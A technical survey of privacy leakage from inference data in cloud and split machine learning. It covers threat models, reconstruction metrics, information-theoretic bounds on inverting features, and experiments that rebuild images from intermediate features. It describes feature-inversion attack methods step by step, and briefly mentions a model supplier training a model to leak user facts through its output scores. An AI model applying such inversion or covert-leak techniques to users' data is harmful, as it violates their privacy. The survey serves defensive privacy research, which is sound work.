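# Privacy of Inference Data in Cloud and Edge Machine Learning: What Features and Outputs Reveal

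## Where a remote model can see a user's data

Inference is the use of a trained model. For example, a phone sends the model a photograph, a sentence or a voice recording, and the model returns an answer. Inference data means the user's input and everything computed from it, including the answer. Many models run on somebody else's computers, so this data leaves the user's control. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Lightweight and Unobtrusive Data Obfuscation at IoT Edge for Remote Inference*, give two examples: PictureThis, an app that sends a photograph of a plant to a server for identification, and Amazon's Alexa, which sends voice recordings to the cloud. The user of the plant app wants the name of a plant, but the company could use the photograph's background to work out where the user was standing.

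Inference data privacy concerns what an outsider can learn from the computation beyond what the user meant to share. Hiding the raw input prevents only part of this leakage, because the model turns the input into intermediate numbers, then scores, then an answer, and each of these may pass through a place where someone else can see it.

### One photograph, from input to label

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *YERBABUENA*, traced the process with a photograph from Tesla's website of a car's steering wheel, dashboard and touchscreen. They gave it to a 1,000-class image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

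An observer can read private details directly from the raw image file, without a sophisticated attack. The map on the touchscreen shows the car in the Yerba Buena Tunnel, part of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland, with a red arrow pointing east towards Oakland. The map is in night mode, so the sun had set. The speedometer reads 53 miles per hour, and the steering wheel has a Tesla emblem. The touchscreen also shows a list of music albums and the car's settings. Unless someone has removed the EXIF metadata that a camera attaches to each picture, an observer can also get the GPS coordinates, date and time, device type and camera settings without looking at the image.

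Inside the classifier the picture passes through a chain of functions. Layer 1 takes the pixels, layer 2 takes the output of layer 1, and so on through all $n$ layers:

$$y = F_n(F_{n-1}(\dots F_1(x)))$$

Features are the numbers a model computes from an input at an intermediate layer. In a classifier of this type, they form a stack of grids. Each grid records how strongly one learned filter responded at each position in the picture, so anyone can display it as an image. The shallow layers respond to edges, corners and contours, and their grids still look like the photograph, so a viewer learns nearly as much from them as from the original. Deeper layers hold more abstract information related to the classes, and their grids are hard to interpret by eye.

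Gu and colleagues tested how deep into a network the grids still resemble the original picture. They displayed each grid as an image, gave it to a second classifier, and measured how far the resulting class probabilities were from those for the original. Their baseline was an observer who knows nothing and gives every class the same probability. They looked for the layer from which onward every grid was at least as far from the original as this baseline. This was layer 4 in a 17-layer network and layer 3 in a 28-layer network. In DenseNet, a 306-layer network, it was layer 21. DenseNet feeds the outputs of earlier layers forward again, so the resemblance disappeared at layer 4 but returned at layer 5.

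This is a fairly coarse test. The second classifier only assigns categories, so a grid on which the car is unrecognizable but the map is still legible could pass as safe. More importantly, visual likeness is the wrong standard when the observer has tools. The deep features still encode whatever the classifier needs for its decision, and Gu and colleagues warn that somebody with suitable access to the preceding layers can reconstruct the input from them, which is called feature inversion. In attribute inference, the observer deduces only one fact about the input, such as a person's sex, without reconstructing it. For example, certain neurons may respond only to the steering wheel in the dashboard picture. An observer who has identified those neurons can use them to tell whether the next user's picture contains a steering wheel.

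The last layer produces the output scores, a list of numbers used to choose the final answer. An image classifier has one score per class, and a language model has one per possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The image service then looks up the names of the classes with the highest scores. For the dashboard photograph, the top five labels were racer, beach wagon, limousine, sports car and cab. None is quite right, but together they show that the picture has to do with a vehicle. The labels do not mention the tunnel, the direction or the speed, but the full list of 1,000 scores may still contain information about them, since it can hold much more than five names can.

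An observer who has the features and the remaining layers can also get the label without inverting the features, by finishing the computation. Gu and colleagues therefore decided to protect the table of class names too. The system they built on this analysis keeps the table, the input and the first layers inside protected hardware, a processor area designed to shut out even the machine's operator.

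Researchers disagree about whether a model's answer should be protected. Xu and colleagues exclude it, arguing that users who join a remote service should not expect to hide the results from that service. That seems fair when the answer is the name of a plant, but it is harder to accept for a medical classifier, where the answer may be the most sensitive item in the exchange. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) includes the answer in its threat model, in which a server may try to reconstruct the input, infer sensitive information about the features or deduce the final prediction.

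### On the device, in the cloud, or split

Where the model runs determines how much of this chain an outsider can see. If the whole model runs on the user's device, the input, features and scores can all stay there. If the model runs in the cloud, the device sends the input and the server computes everything else. In split inference, the device runs the first layers and sends the resulting features, instead of the raw input, to a server that runs the remaining layers.

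The simplest way to keep the data private would be to run the whole model on the device, but Xu and colleagues explain why companies often don't. Large models need more computing power and battery than a small device has. The model is also valuable, and somebody could copy it from the device's memory. A leaked model makes it easier to craft inputs that fool it. Split inference could ease both problems, since the device does only part of the work and never receives the complete model. However, a device that runs only the first layer or two of a network like those above sends out something close to the picture itself. Running more layers takes more computation, and one design that Xu and colleagues reviewed put 11 to 13 convolutional layers, which apply the filters, on the device.

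The observer's knowledge of the model matters as much as the depth of the cut. An observer with white-box access knows the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see results. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), a survey, makes the same distinction between having the entire classifier and having only its prediction interface. Black-box access is weaker, but it can be enough for feature inversion. The observer submits their own pictures, collects the features that come back, and trains a second network to turn features into pictures. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) adds a gray-box attacker, who uses the same method but also knows the architecture of the layers on the device and can design the second network accordingly.

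It is risky to assume that the first layers stay secret, because the company that runs the server has often supplied them. Xu and colleagues point out a further weakness in designs that give every device the same first layers and disguise the features before sending them. A single user who colludes with the server can reveal the method of disguise, compromising the privacy of all the other users.

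### Who may be watching

The server's operator can see the most user data. Researchers usually assume that the operator is honest but curious, meaning that it runs the agreed computation faithfully and then studies whatever data passed through the server. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference* considers inference that passes through two such servers, one near the user and one distant, and allows them to pool the data they observe. Gu and colleagues also list cloud administrators who leak data on purpose among the threats. An intruder who breaks in through an unknown software flaw gains access to much the same data, including files on disk and snapshots of memory.

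Someone on the network between device and server can read everything sent over an unencrypted connection. Encryption hides the content but normally leaves the size and timing of the messages exposed. The model's supplier, which may not be the company that runs the server, knows the parameters and could have trained the model to encode an extra fact about the user in its output scores. Someone near the device may be able to pick up its electromagnetic emissions while it computes. Timing, traffic and emissions are side channels, which leak information through how a computation runs rather than through its result.

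These observers reach the data by six paths.

| Path | What the observer has | What the observer may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Features to reconstructed input | Features from the network or the server's memory | A copy of the picture or text, more or less faithful |
| Features to attribute | Features | One fact, such as the presence of a steering wheel |
| Output to attribute or input | Output scores or the label | The category "vehicle", a fact that no label names, or an approximate input |
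| Location | The picture, its metadata, or features computed from it | Where the user was, such as the Yerba Buena Tunnel |
| Side channels | Timing, traffic or emissions | Clues to the input, the model or the answer |
| Plaintext at an endpoint | Access to the device, or to a server that handles unencrypted data | Everything in unencrypted form at that point |

Location is technically another attribute, but it has its own row because it can leak in several ways at once. In the dashboard photograph, the map shows it, and the metadata may also record the coordinates. The last row is easy to overlook because designers of defences tend to assume that it doesn't apply. Gu and colleagues assume that the user's device is uncompromised and do not consider side-channel attacks on the protected hardware. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference* also treats the user's device as trusted. These assumptions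 are reasonable for papers about servers, but neither design protects a user whose phone is infected.

### Data for an answer and data for training

A large related literature covers the data a model was trained on, rather than the data users send it. The best-known attack on training data is membership inference. *GAMIN* (2019), a paper on black-box attacks, defines this as an attempt, given a record and a trained model, to decide whether the record was in the training set. If the training data came from a hospital, learning that a record was included can be damaging, since it shows that a particular person was a patient. Property inference seeks facts about all or part of the training set, and training-data extraction recovers the records themselves.

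None of this applies to the driver in the tunnel, whose photograph was not in the classifier's training data when somebody submitted it. Even if a model reveals nothing about its training set, the operator of the server it runs on may still read every incoming picture. Those pictures become part of the training-data problem only if the service keeps them and later trains on them.

Attacks that recover training data are easy to confuse with attacks that recover a user's input because the same term is used for both. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* uses "model inversion" for recovering training data, while *How Breakable Is Privacy* uses it for rebuilding a user's input from features. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts privacy attacks into data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction,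 with no separate heading for the data a user submits for an answer.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers can measure how closely an attacker's rebuilt image matches the original using peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which averages the squared difference between the two images across all pixels and puts the result on a decibel scale. For brightness values between 0 and 1, *LightSplit* (2026), a paper on training split models, gives the formula as $-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is that average. A higher PSNR means a closer copy, and an increase of ten decibels means a tenth of the MSE.

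Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It runs both images through a trained neural network and combines the differences between their features across positions and layers. A lower LPIPS means the images should look more alike to a person.

Zhang and colleagues built it because pixel differences miss much of what people notice. Blurring an image, for example, can make it look plainly worse while the pixel error stays small. They showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. Pixel distance agreed with the human choices 63.2% of the time and distances between deep features 67 to 69%, against a ceiling of 73.9% set by how often people agreed with each other. The gain is real, but the test was narrow. The patches were 64 pixels square,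 a size chosen partly to focus attention on low-level similarity rather than what the picture showed, and the test did not measure whether a stranger could identify a person or read a sign.

The MSE and PSNR of a reconstructed photograph can be misleading about whether a number plate in it is readable. Suppose the plate covers one per cent of the photograph and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A copy that is wrong by 0.5 at every pixel of the plate and perfect everywhere else has an MSE of 0.0025 and a PSNR of 26 decibels, which is a respectable score even though the plate is gone. If every pixel in the copy is instead too bright by 0.3, with none pushed past the top of the scale, the MSE is 0.09 and the PSNR is about 10.5 decibels. That score looks like a failed attack, but every character on the plate is still legible.

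Real images show the same split between image-quality scores and legibility. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, compared methods for sharpening low-resolution photographs that contain text and ran text-recognition software on the results. Plain interpolation had the best PSNR, 27.86, but the worst reading score, 33.5 out of 100. A generative method called DiT4SR had a PSNR of 24.36 and a reading score of 48.1. LPIPS predicted legibility no better, since the methods with the best and worst LPIPS, 0.231 and 0.394, both had reading scores of about 40. Only 54% of the words the software found in DiT4SR's images were right, against 69% for plain interpolation, because generative methods invent sharp text where the image has too little detail to recover it. An attacker who can read a licence plate in a reconstruction may therefore be reading the wrong number.

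Part of the problem is averaging over the whole image. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the view that PSNR correlates poorly with recognition accuracy. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues, 2026) measured image quality on the plate alone, in straightened synthetic pictures, and found that it tracked character reading closely enough to stand in for it during training. The two positions are compatible if the score covers only the region that matters. *LightSplit* similarly also reports scores for the foreground alone, because in pictures with large black backgrounds, matching black pixels can hide a failed reconstruction.

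In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 14 classifiers and had five annotators judge whether each reconstructed image was recognisable. They then compared the resulting ranking of the classifiers with the rankings from the usual measures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, LPIPS reached 0.40 and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, reached 0.29. The attacks worked from gradients, the update signals of training, so the study tests the measures but has little bearing on how well feature inversion works. Sun and colleagues also replaced the annotators with a classifier that had to name the object in each reconstructed image. One with 82% accuracy on ordinary test images reached 0.70, while one with 65% accuracy reached only 0.50, so this type of privacy score depends heavily on the accuracy of the classifier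 used to compute it.

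## What theorems say about recovering an input from its features

A reconstruction score measures how well one attack works. A poor reconstruction could mean that the features are safe or just that the attack was weak, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021) describes an attack on NeuraCrypt, a scheme that encoded medical data with a secret random neural network. The attack began with a 1% advantage, but after a series of refinements it broke the scheme completely. Theorems can cover every possible attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, but only under assumptions about the data, the encoder (here, the layers that run on the user's device) and what counts as a successful attack.

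### Later layers cannot add information, but may keep all of it

Mutual information, written $I(x;z)$, measures how far seeing $z$ reduces an observer's uncertainty about $x$. Its unit is the bit, or the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a network computes features $z_1$ from the input and then computes $z_2$ from $z_1$ alone. The data-processing inequality says that

$$I(x;z_2) \le I(x;z_1)$$

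or, as Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, put it, that postprocessing cannot increase information. The second layer receives nothing of the photograph except what the first layer passed on. The attacker is in the same position, since a reconstruction cannot hold more information about the input than the features did. Any further detail in it, such as a sharp but invented number plate, comes from what the attacker already knew about pictures of that kind.

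The inequality still allows a layer to keep all the information it receives. For example, a layer that doubles every number discards nothing. Researchers have also proved that language models generally give different texts different features. Training makes a classifier keep what it needs to choose the label, but ordinarily does nothing to make it drop the rest. The deep features of the dashboard photograph need only indicate "vehicle", but no theorem rules out that they also contain the map.

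The features must also carry enough information for the server to compute the answer. With ten equally common classes and perfect accuracy, this minimum is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. In *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026) averaged all the training images of each digit in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The average 7, 1 or 0 looked much like the individual ones, so an attacker who learns only the label can produce a fair copy. This did not work on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, because photographs in the same class differ too much. Hwang and colleagues conclude that if a paper claims to keep reconstructions of MNIST digits worse than these averages while still classifying the digits accurately, its attack was probably too weak.

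### Local differential privacy and what it costs

A very strict promise about features is that they look nearly the same whatever the input was. Local differential privacy makes this precise. The device randomises its output before sending it, so that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any possible output $z$,

$$P(z \mid x) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(z \mid x').$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, the output is independent of the input. At $\varepsilon = 1$, any output is at most about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under another.

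This conflicts with the purpose of sending features, because the server must use them to distinguish a cat from a dog. If the two classes are equally common, the definition implies that no classifier's accuracy can exceed $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$. An accuracy of 99% requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.6, which allows an output to be 99 times as likely under one photograph as under another.

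A weaker privacy goal is to let encodings reveal an input's label but not distinguish it from other inputs with the same label, so that an attacker could tell a cat from a dog but not one cat from another. *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves that even this goal is mostly unachievable. In the paper's privacy game, an attacker picks two inputs with the same label, receives an encoding of one of them, and has to guess which. The theorems concern data encoded for training, but the argument depends on predicting labels from encodings, which the server also does in split inference.

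The first version of the argument applies when the same encoding can be used to answer many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows a person or was taken indoors. The attacker trains a classifier for each question, runs all of them on the encoding, and compares the results with the true answers for the two candidates. Two random pictures have the same answer to only about half of the questions, so the results identify which candidate was encoded, even if the classifiers make some mistakes.

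A separate theorem covers encodings built for a single task. Suppose no efficient method reaches 95% accuracy on the task, but a classifier using the encoding is correct 90% of the time in each class. An efficient attacker can then win the guessing game about 85% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The exception is an encoding that contains only the correct label, which is perfectly private in this sense and perfectly useful. However, a device that could work out the label itself would not need the server.

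Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, measured how much accuracy a split classifier loses under differential privacy. They tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. They added enough noise to the features to guarantee a minimum reconstruction error against a restricted class of attackers, calculating the noise once from differential privacy and once from their own measure. For a guaranteed mean squared error (MSE) of 0.01, accuracy was 33% with differential privacy and 87.5% with their measure. Even for the much weaker guarantee of 0.00001, the figures were 64.6% and 93.1%. The comparison is a little unfair to differential privacy because its noise also protects against the guessing game, which the test doesn't measure.

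A compromise called metric differential privacy requires only that inputs within some distance of each other give similar features. Hwang and colleagues object that this distance often has no clear meaning, especially when researchers define it on features instead of pixels. Calculating how much noise to add also requires the network's greatest possible sensitivity, which is NP-hard to compute, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

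Carlini and colleagues say that their theorems leave open whether an encoding can prevent reconstruction. An attacker may be able to tell which of two photographs a user sent but be unable to reconstruct a photograph without candidates to choose from.

### A lower limit on the attacker's error

Maeng and colleagues proved such a limit for encoders that add noise. The proof is easiest to follow when the input is a single number $x$. The device computes $f(x)$, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and sends the result $z$. The attacker knows $f$, $\sigma$ and the distribution $\pi$ of inputs, and can use any method to compute a guess $\hat{x}$ from $z$.

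1. Measure how sharply the features respond to the input. The Fisher information is $I(x) = f'(x)^2/\sigma^2$. It is large when a small change in the input moves the features by much more than the noise does.
2. Measure what the attacker knows in advance. The prior information is $S = \mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac{d}{dx}\log \pi(x))^2\big]$. It is large when inputs cluster tightly, so that a blind guess is already good.
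3. Let $a = \hat{x} - x$ be the attacker's error, and let $b = \tfrac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p(z,x)$, where $p(z,x)$ is the joint density of features and input. The guess depends on $z$ alone, so if $x$ rises by one unit while $z$ stays fixed, the error falls by exactly one. Integration by parts turns this fact into $\mathbb{E}[ab] = 1$.
4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that $\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,\mathbb{E}[b^2] \ge (\mathbb{E}[ab])^2$, and the right-hand side is 1.
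5. Since $\log p(z,x) = \log p(z \mid x) + \log \pi(x)$, and the cross terms average to zero, $\mathbb{E}[b^2] = \mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S$.

Together, steps 4 and 5 give the van Trees inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{x}-x)^2\big] \ge \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S}.$$

A picture has $d$ numbers instead of one. The derivative becomes the Jacobian $J(x)$, a table of how much each feature changes with each pixel value, and the Fisher information becomes the matrix $J(x)^{\top}J(x)/\sigma^2$. The prior information $S$ becomes a matrix too. The bound of Maeng and colleagues uses only the trace of each, which is the sum of its diagonal entries:

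$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big] \ge \frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]) + \mathrm{Tr}(S)}.$$

For this to apply to an ordinary network, the designer has to replace functions that have kinks with smooth ones and add noise to the features.

The term $S$ makes the bound cover every attacker. Earlier work left it out and relied on the Cramér–Rao bound, which holds only for unbiased attackers. An attacker is unbiased if their guesses would average out to the true input over many attacks on the same picture with fresh noise. Real attackers are almost always biased. For example, one who always guesses the average picture has an error equal to the variance of the data, however much noise the device adds. In a test on synthetic Gaussian inputs of 784 numbers, an attacker who used the distribution of the data had an error below the Cramér–Rao bound. The new bound held, and as the noise grew it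 levelled off at the error of guessing without the features.

### Counting each direction separately

The bound has a serious weakness. It shrinks as the device adds less noise and reaches zero when there is none, yet many networks without noise are hard to invert in practice. Hwang and colleagues, writing in August 2026, traced the problem to the trace, which adds up the information in all directions before the division. A direction here is a pattern of change across the pixels, such as the whole picture getting brighter. If the features record one direction very precisely, the sum is large and the bound is small, even if the features record almost nothing about any other direction. Applying step 4 to whole matrices avoids this:

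$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{MSE}\big] \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}[I(x)] + S\big)^{-1}\Big).$$

The old bound inverts a trace, and the new one takes the trace of an inverse. The new bound is never smaller than the old one.

Consider an input with two dimensions. The expected Fisher information has eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, meaning that the features record one direction very precisely and the other hardly at all. Let the prior information be the identity matrix, so that each direction adds 1. The old bound is

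$$\frac{2}{(100 + 0.01) + (1 + 1)} = \frac{2}{102.01} \approx 0.02,$$

and the new bound is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{100 + 1} + \frac{1}{0.01 + 1}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.99) = 0.5.$$

Without any features, both bounds would be 1. Under the old bound, an attacker might recover nearly everything. Under the new bound of 0.5, half of the uncertainty must remain. However, 99% of that half lies in the second direction, and the bound allows an attacker to recover the first almost exactly. The new bound therefore doesn't guarantee the user's privacy if the first direction is the one that matters to them.

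For an encoder with no noise, Hwang and colleagues count only the directions in which the input can change without affecting the features, for every picture. The bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{d}\mathrm{Tr}\big((U^{\top}SU)^{-1}\big)$, where the columns of the matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions. In the example, if the second eigenvalue were zero, the bound would again be 0.5. If it were tiny but not zero, the bound would drop to zero, because without noise an attacker could in principle amplify even a very weak signal.

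This condition is hard to meet, because a network that ignores the background of one picture and the foreground of another may have no direction that it ignores in every picture. The bound then does not account for what the network discards. In their experiments, Hwang and colleagues relaxed the condition and treated a direction as discarded if its eigenvalue was less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. When they raised the threshold to a hundredth, some attacks did better than the noise-free bounds allowed. With a threshold of zero, the bounds always held but were very loose. The theorem does not cover thresholds above zero, so the tighter noise-free bounds rest partly on a threshold that happened to work in the experiments.

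The tests of the bounds were otherwise encouraging. With linear encoders and Gaussian data, the best possible attack has an exact formula, and its error equaled the bound. Hwang and colleagues also tried two attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One used an image generator to guide a search for the input that best explained the features, and the other trained a network to invert the encoder. Neither attack's error was below the bound. With deep, trained encoders, the errors were well above it. Hwang and colleagues leave open two possible explanations, that the bound misses some of the difficulty that depth adds or that better attacks exist.

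They also extended the bound from MSE to the perceptual measure LPIPS. The extended bound is high when the encoder discards the directions to which LPIPS is most sensitive, and low when it keeps them. No attack violated it, but it was looser than the MSE version. It was also nearly flat for encoders with fewer features than the input has pixel values, the case where a designer would most want guidance.

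### An account of what makes inversion hard

*How Breakable Is Privacy* approaches the question through entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe something. If a network adds no noise, the same input always gives the same features. The information that the features carry about the input, $I(x;z)$, then equals the entropy of the features, $H(z)$, and the uncertainty that remains about the input is $H(x \mid z) = H(x) - H(z)$. Fano's inequality links this remainder to the probability $P_e$ that the attacker fails to name the right input out of $|X|$ possible ones:

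$$P_e \ge \frac{H(x \mid z) - 1}{\log_2 |X|}.$$

If the input is one of about a million ($2^{20}$) equally likely pictures and the features carry 10 bits of information about the input, the attacker fails to identify the picture at least 45% ($9/20$) of the time.

However, the inequality counts a guess as a failure if even one pixel is wrong, whereas a close copy usually satisfies an attacker. The paper keeps the formula but redefines failure as a lack of perceptual similarity. This isn't quite enough, because if 256 pictures count as close to any given one, a successful guess still leaves up to 8 bits of uncertainty about which of them is the original. Accounting for those bits lowers the guaranteed failure rate in the example from 45% to about 8%.

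From this analysis the paper builds a criterion for the difficulty of inversion:

$$D \propto \frac{H(x \mid z)}{H(z)^{k_1}\,\delta(z)^{k_2}}.$$

Here $\delta(z)$ is the average number of non-zero features, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants whose values the paper does not specify. The criterion includes the number of non-zero features because an attacker needs enough of them to train an inverting network. According to the paper, it matters more whether the features still distinguish one input from another. If they do, dropping some at random gives little protection, since the inverting network learns to compensate for the missing ones. The criterion shows designers what to reduce, but unlike the Fisher bounds it does not guarantee any particular error.

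The paper checks this account on CIFAR-10, using a neural network to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information at successive depths. In a plain convolutional network, both the information and the number of non-zero features fell with depth, and attacks became less successful. ResNet-18 has skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Within a block of layers, these connections kept the number of non-zero features from falling, and the information fell only slightly.

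One result fits the criterion less well. The fourth layer of ResNet-18 carried more information than the second layer of the plain network, but a gradient-based search for the input did no better there. The paper attributes this to the search method, which works poorly in deep networks. Features can therefore hold information that one attack fails to extract but a better attack might recover.

### PAC privacy

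Xiao and Devadas proposed PAC privacy, a guarantee that covers any goal an attacker might have. The name comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when learning succeeds. A user draws data from a distribution and releases the output of a computation on it. The attacker knows both the distribution and the computation, and succeeds by meeting a chosen criterion, such as rebuilding a picture to within a certain error, naming the person in it, or getting a single bit right. The computation is private at a given level if no attacker, even one with unlimited computing power, can meet the criterion with more than a stated probability.

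The central theorem follows from the data-processing inequality. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's best chance of success before seeing the output and $p$ the chance afterwards. With information in nats,

$$p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le I(x;z).$$

In one of Xiao and Devadas's examples, the attacker must identify one record among 100 equally likely ones, so $p_0$ is 1%. If the output reveals 1 nat, the chance of success rises to at most 36%. The right-hand side does not depend on the criterion, so limiting the mutual information restricts every attack at once. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) uses this property to protect a model's predictions.

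To enforce the limit, Xiao and Devadas run the computation on many samples from the distribution, measure how the outputs vary, and add Gaussian noise shaped to that variation. They don't need to analyze the computation, which could be a neural network too complicated for a worst-case proof. When the outputs vary mainly in a few directions, the noise can be much smaller than differential privacy requires.

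The theorem's generality makes its limit on an attacker's success loose. For example, if a classifier has ten equally common classes, an output that consists only of the correct label carries 2.3 nats of information. If the 100 candidates are spread evenly over the classes, an attacker who sees the label has a 10% chance of picking the right one, but the theorem guarantees only that the chance is below about 64%. A yes-or-no attribute is even harder to protect. To guarantee that an attacker has less than a 60% chance of guessing a fact that is true of half of all users, the theorem requires limiting the information to about 0.02 nats, less than a hundredth of what the label carries. When the secret is a single bit, this approach therefore has the same conflict with usefulness as local differential privacy.

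When a user sends several outputs computed from the same input, together they can reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which covers text generated one token at a time, notes that earlier results on repeated releases either require queries fixed in advance or a new secret drawn at each step, or let leakage grow with the square of the number of releases. Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024), in *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, report a much better trade-off between usefulness and privacy than earlier ways of accounting for leakage gave. Hwang and colleagues accept that this line of work allows more general bounds than their own, but object that nobody has evaluated those bounds against realistic attacks.

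### How far the Fisher bounds reach

The Fisher bounds assume that the density of inputs varies smoothly. Photographs violate this assumption because a small random change to one rarely gives another natural photograph. Both teams therefore added Gaussian noise to every image before encoding it, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in the main tests of Maeng and colleagues and 0.1 in those of Hwang and colleagues. The bounds then limit recovery of the noisy image. An attacker who recovered the original photograph perfectly but none of the noise would still have an MSE of 0.0625 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so a guaranteed minimum error below those values does not rule out perfect recovery of the original photograph.

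When Maeng and colleagues reduced the speckle to 0.01, an attack on CIFAR-10 reconstructed images with less error than the bound allows. They suspect the cause was their estimate of the prior information $S$, which has to come from sample images and can understate what an attacker knows. Hwang and colleagues used a ready-made image generator to estimate $S$ more accurately, but their estimate still failed a mathematical consistency check in some directions.

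The images in these tests were also tiny, and neither team checked its bounds on any detailed enough to show a legible street sign. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. A one-megapixel colour photograph has three million, so its full Fisher information matrix would have nine trillion entries. Each point that Hwang and colleagues plotted for MNIST and CIFAR-10 averages the results for 16 images.

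Every one of these bounds is an average over the population, so a service could satisfy the bound while completely exposing one user in a hundred. The averaging is unavoidable because, for any fixed photograph, an attack that always outputs that photograph is right without looking at the features. Maeng and colleagues suggest having the device compute the Fisher information of each input so that it can catch unusually leaky inputs before sending their features. This would work as a warning, but the guarantee against arbitrary attackers would still hold only on average.

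The bounds also don't cover attribute inference, which Maeng and colleagues left to future work. For example, an encoder could reduce a CIFAR-sized portrait to one number, a weighted sum of the pixels that happens to reveal whether the person wears glasses. This encoder discards 3,071 of the 3,072 directions, so if the prior information is the same in every direction, the noise-free bound reaches 99.97% of its maximum, even though the attacker always learns whether the person wears glasses. Hwang and colleagues' extension for LPIPS also works for other smooth functions of the input, so it could in principle limit what an attacker learns about a quantity such as age, but they tested it only on LPIPS.

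## Experiments that rebuild images from features

Rebuilding a recognisable photograph from its features shows that the features held enough information to do so. In 2019, attacks on a small network produced barely recognisable copies once six of its layers ran on the device. By November 2026, researchers could rebuild sharp images from the features of large modern networks, and a separate vision model gave these images the same labels as the originals about 80% of the time.

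*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) tested the two methods that most later attacks build on. One searches for an image whose features match those the server received. The other trains a network to turn features back into images.

### Searching for an image with the same features

The search needs white-box access to the layers on the device. Let $f$ stand for those layers, $x_0$ for the user's photograph and $f(x_0)$ for the features the server received.

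1. The attacker starts with a plain grey image $x$.
2. They run it through the layers and measure the squared distance between $f(x)$ and $f(x_0)$.
3. They add a penalty for roughness, called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. They calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect this total, and adjust all the pixels slightly so that it falls.
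5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, about 500 times for early layers and 5,000 times for deep ones.

In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x).$$

The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, is a crude substitute for knowing what photographs look like. When the device runs many layers, very different images can have nearly the same features, so the attacker has to rely more on the penalty. A follow-up article, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge–Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2020), set $\lambda$ to zero for every layer before the first fully connected one (a layer in which each output depends on every input). Matching the features was enough for those earlier layers.

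### Training a network to run the layers backwards

The second method needs only black-box access. From their own pictures $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the resulting features, the attacker trains an inverse network $g$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2.$$

The inverse network can have a completely different architecture from the layers it reverses. Once the attacker has trained it, it rebuilds a user's picture in a single pass, whereas the search has to start over for every picture.

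He et al. tried both methods on a network with six convolutional layers that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the inverse network once on pictures of the same kind as the classifier's training data and once on random noise. The table gives the PSNR of the rebuilt images in decibels.

| Last layer on the device | Search | Inverse network, similar pictures | Inverse network, random noise |
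|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 37.6 | 49.0 | 48.6 |
| Fourth convolution | 19.5 | 19.4 | 12.8 |
| Sixth convolution | 13.4 | 14.0 | 12.4 |

The first split comes directly after a convolution, which is linear, so an inverse network can learn to undo it without being trained on photographs. By the fourth layer, the attacker needs to know what kind of picture to expect. Having the classifier's exact training set helped little at that layer, raising the PSNR from 19.4 to 19.8.

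He and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the server's layers and some labelled pictures of the right kind, but can neither see the device's layers nor submit pictures to them. The attacker trains a substitute for the device's layers until the substitute and the server's layers together classify the pictures correctly, then runs the search on the substitute. On CIFAR-10 this worked only for the first layer, and it depended on knowing the architecture. With the right architecture but different training pictures, the rebuilt pictures had an SSIM of 0.91, where 1 means identical to the original. When the architecture was wrong too, the SSIM fell to 0.16.

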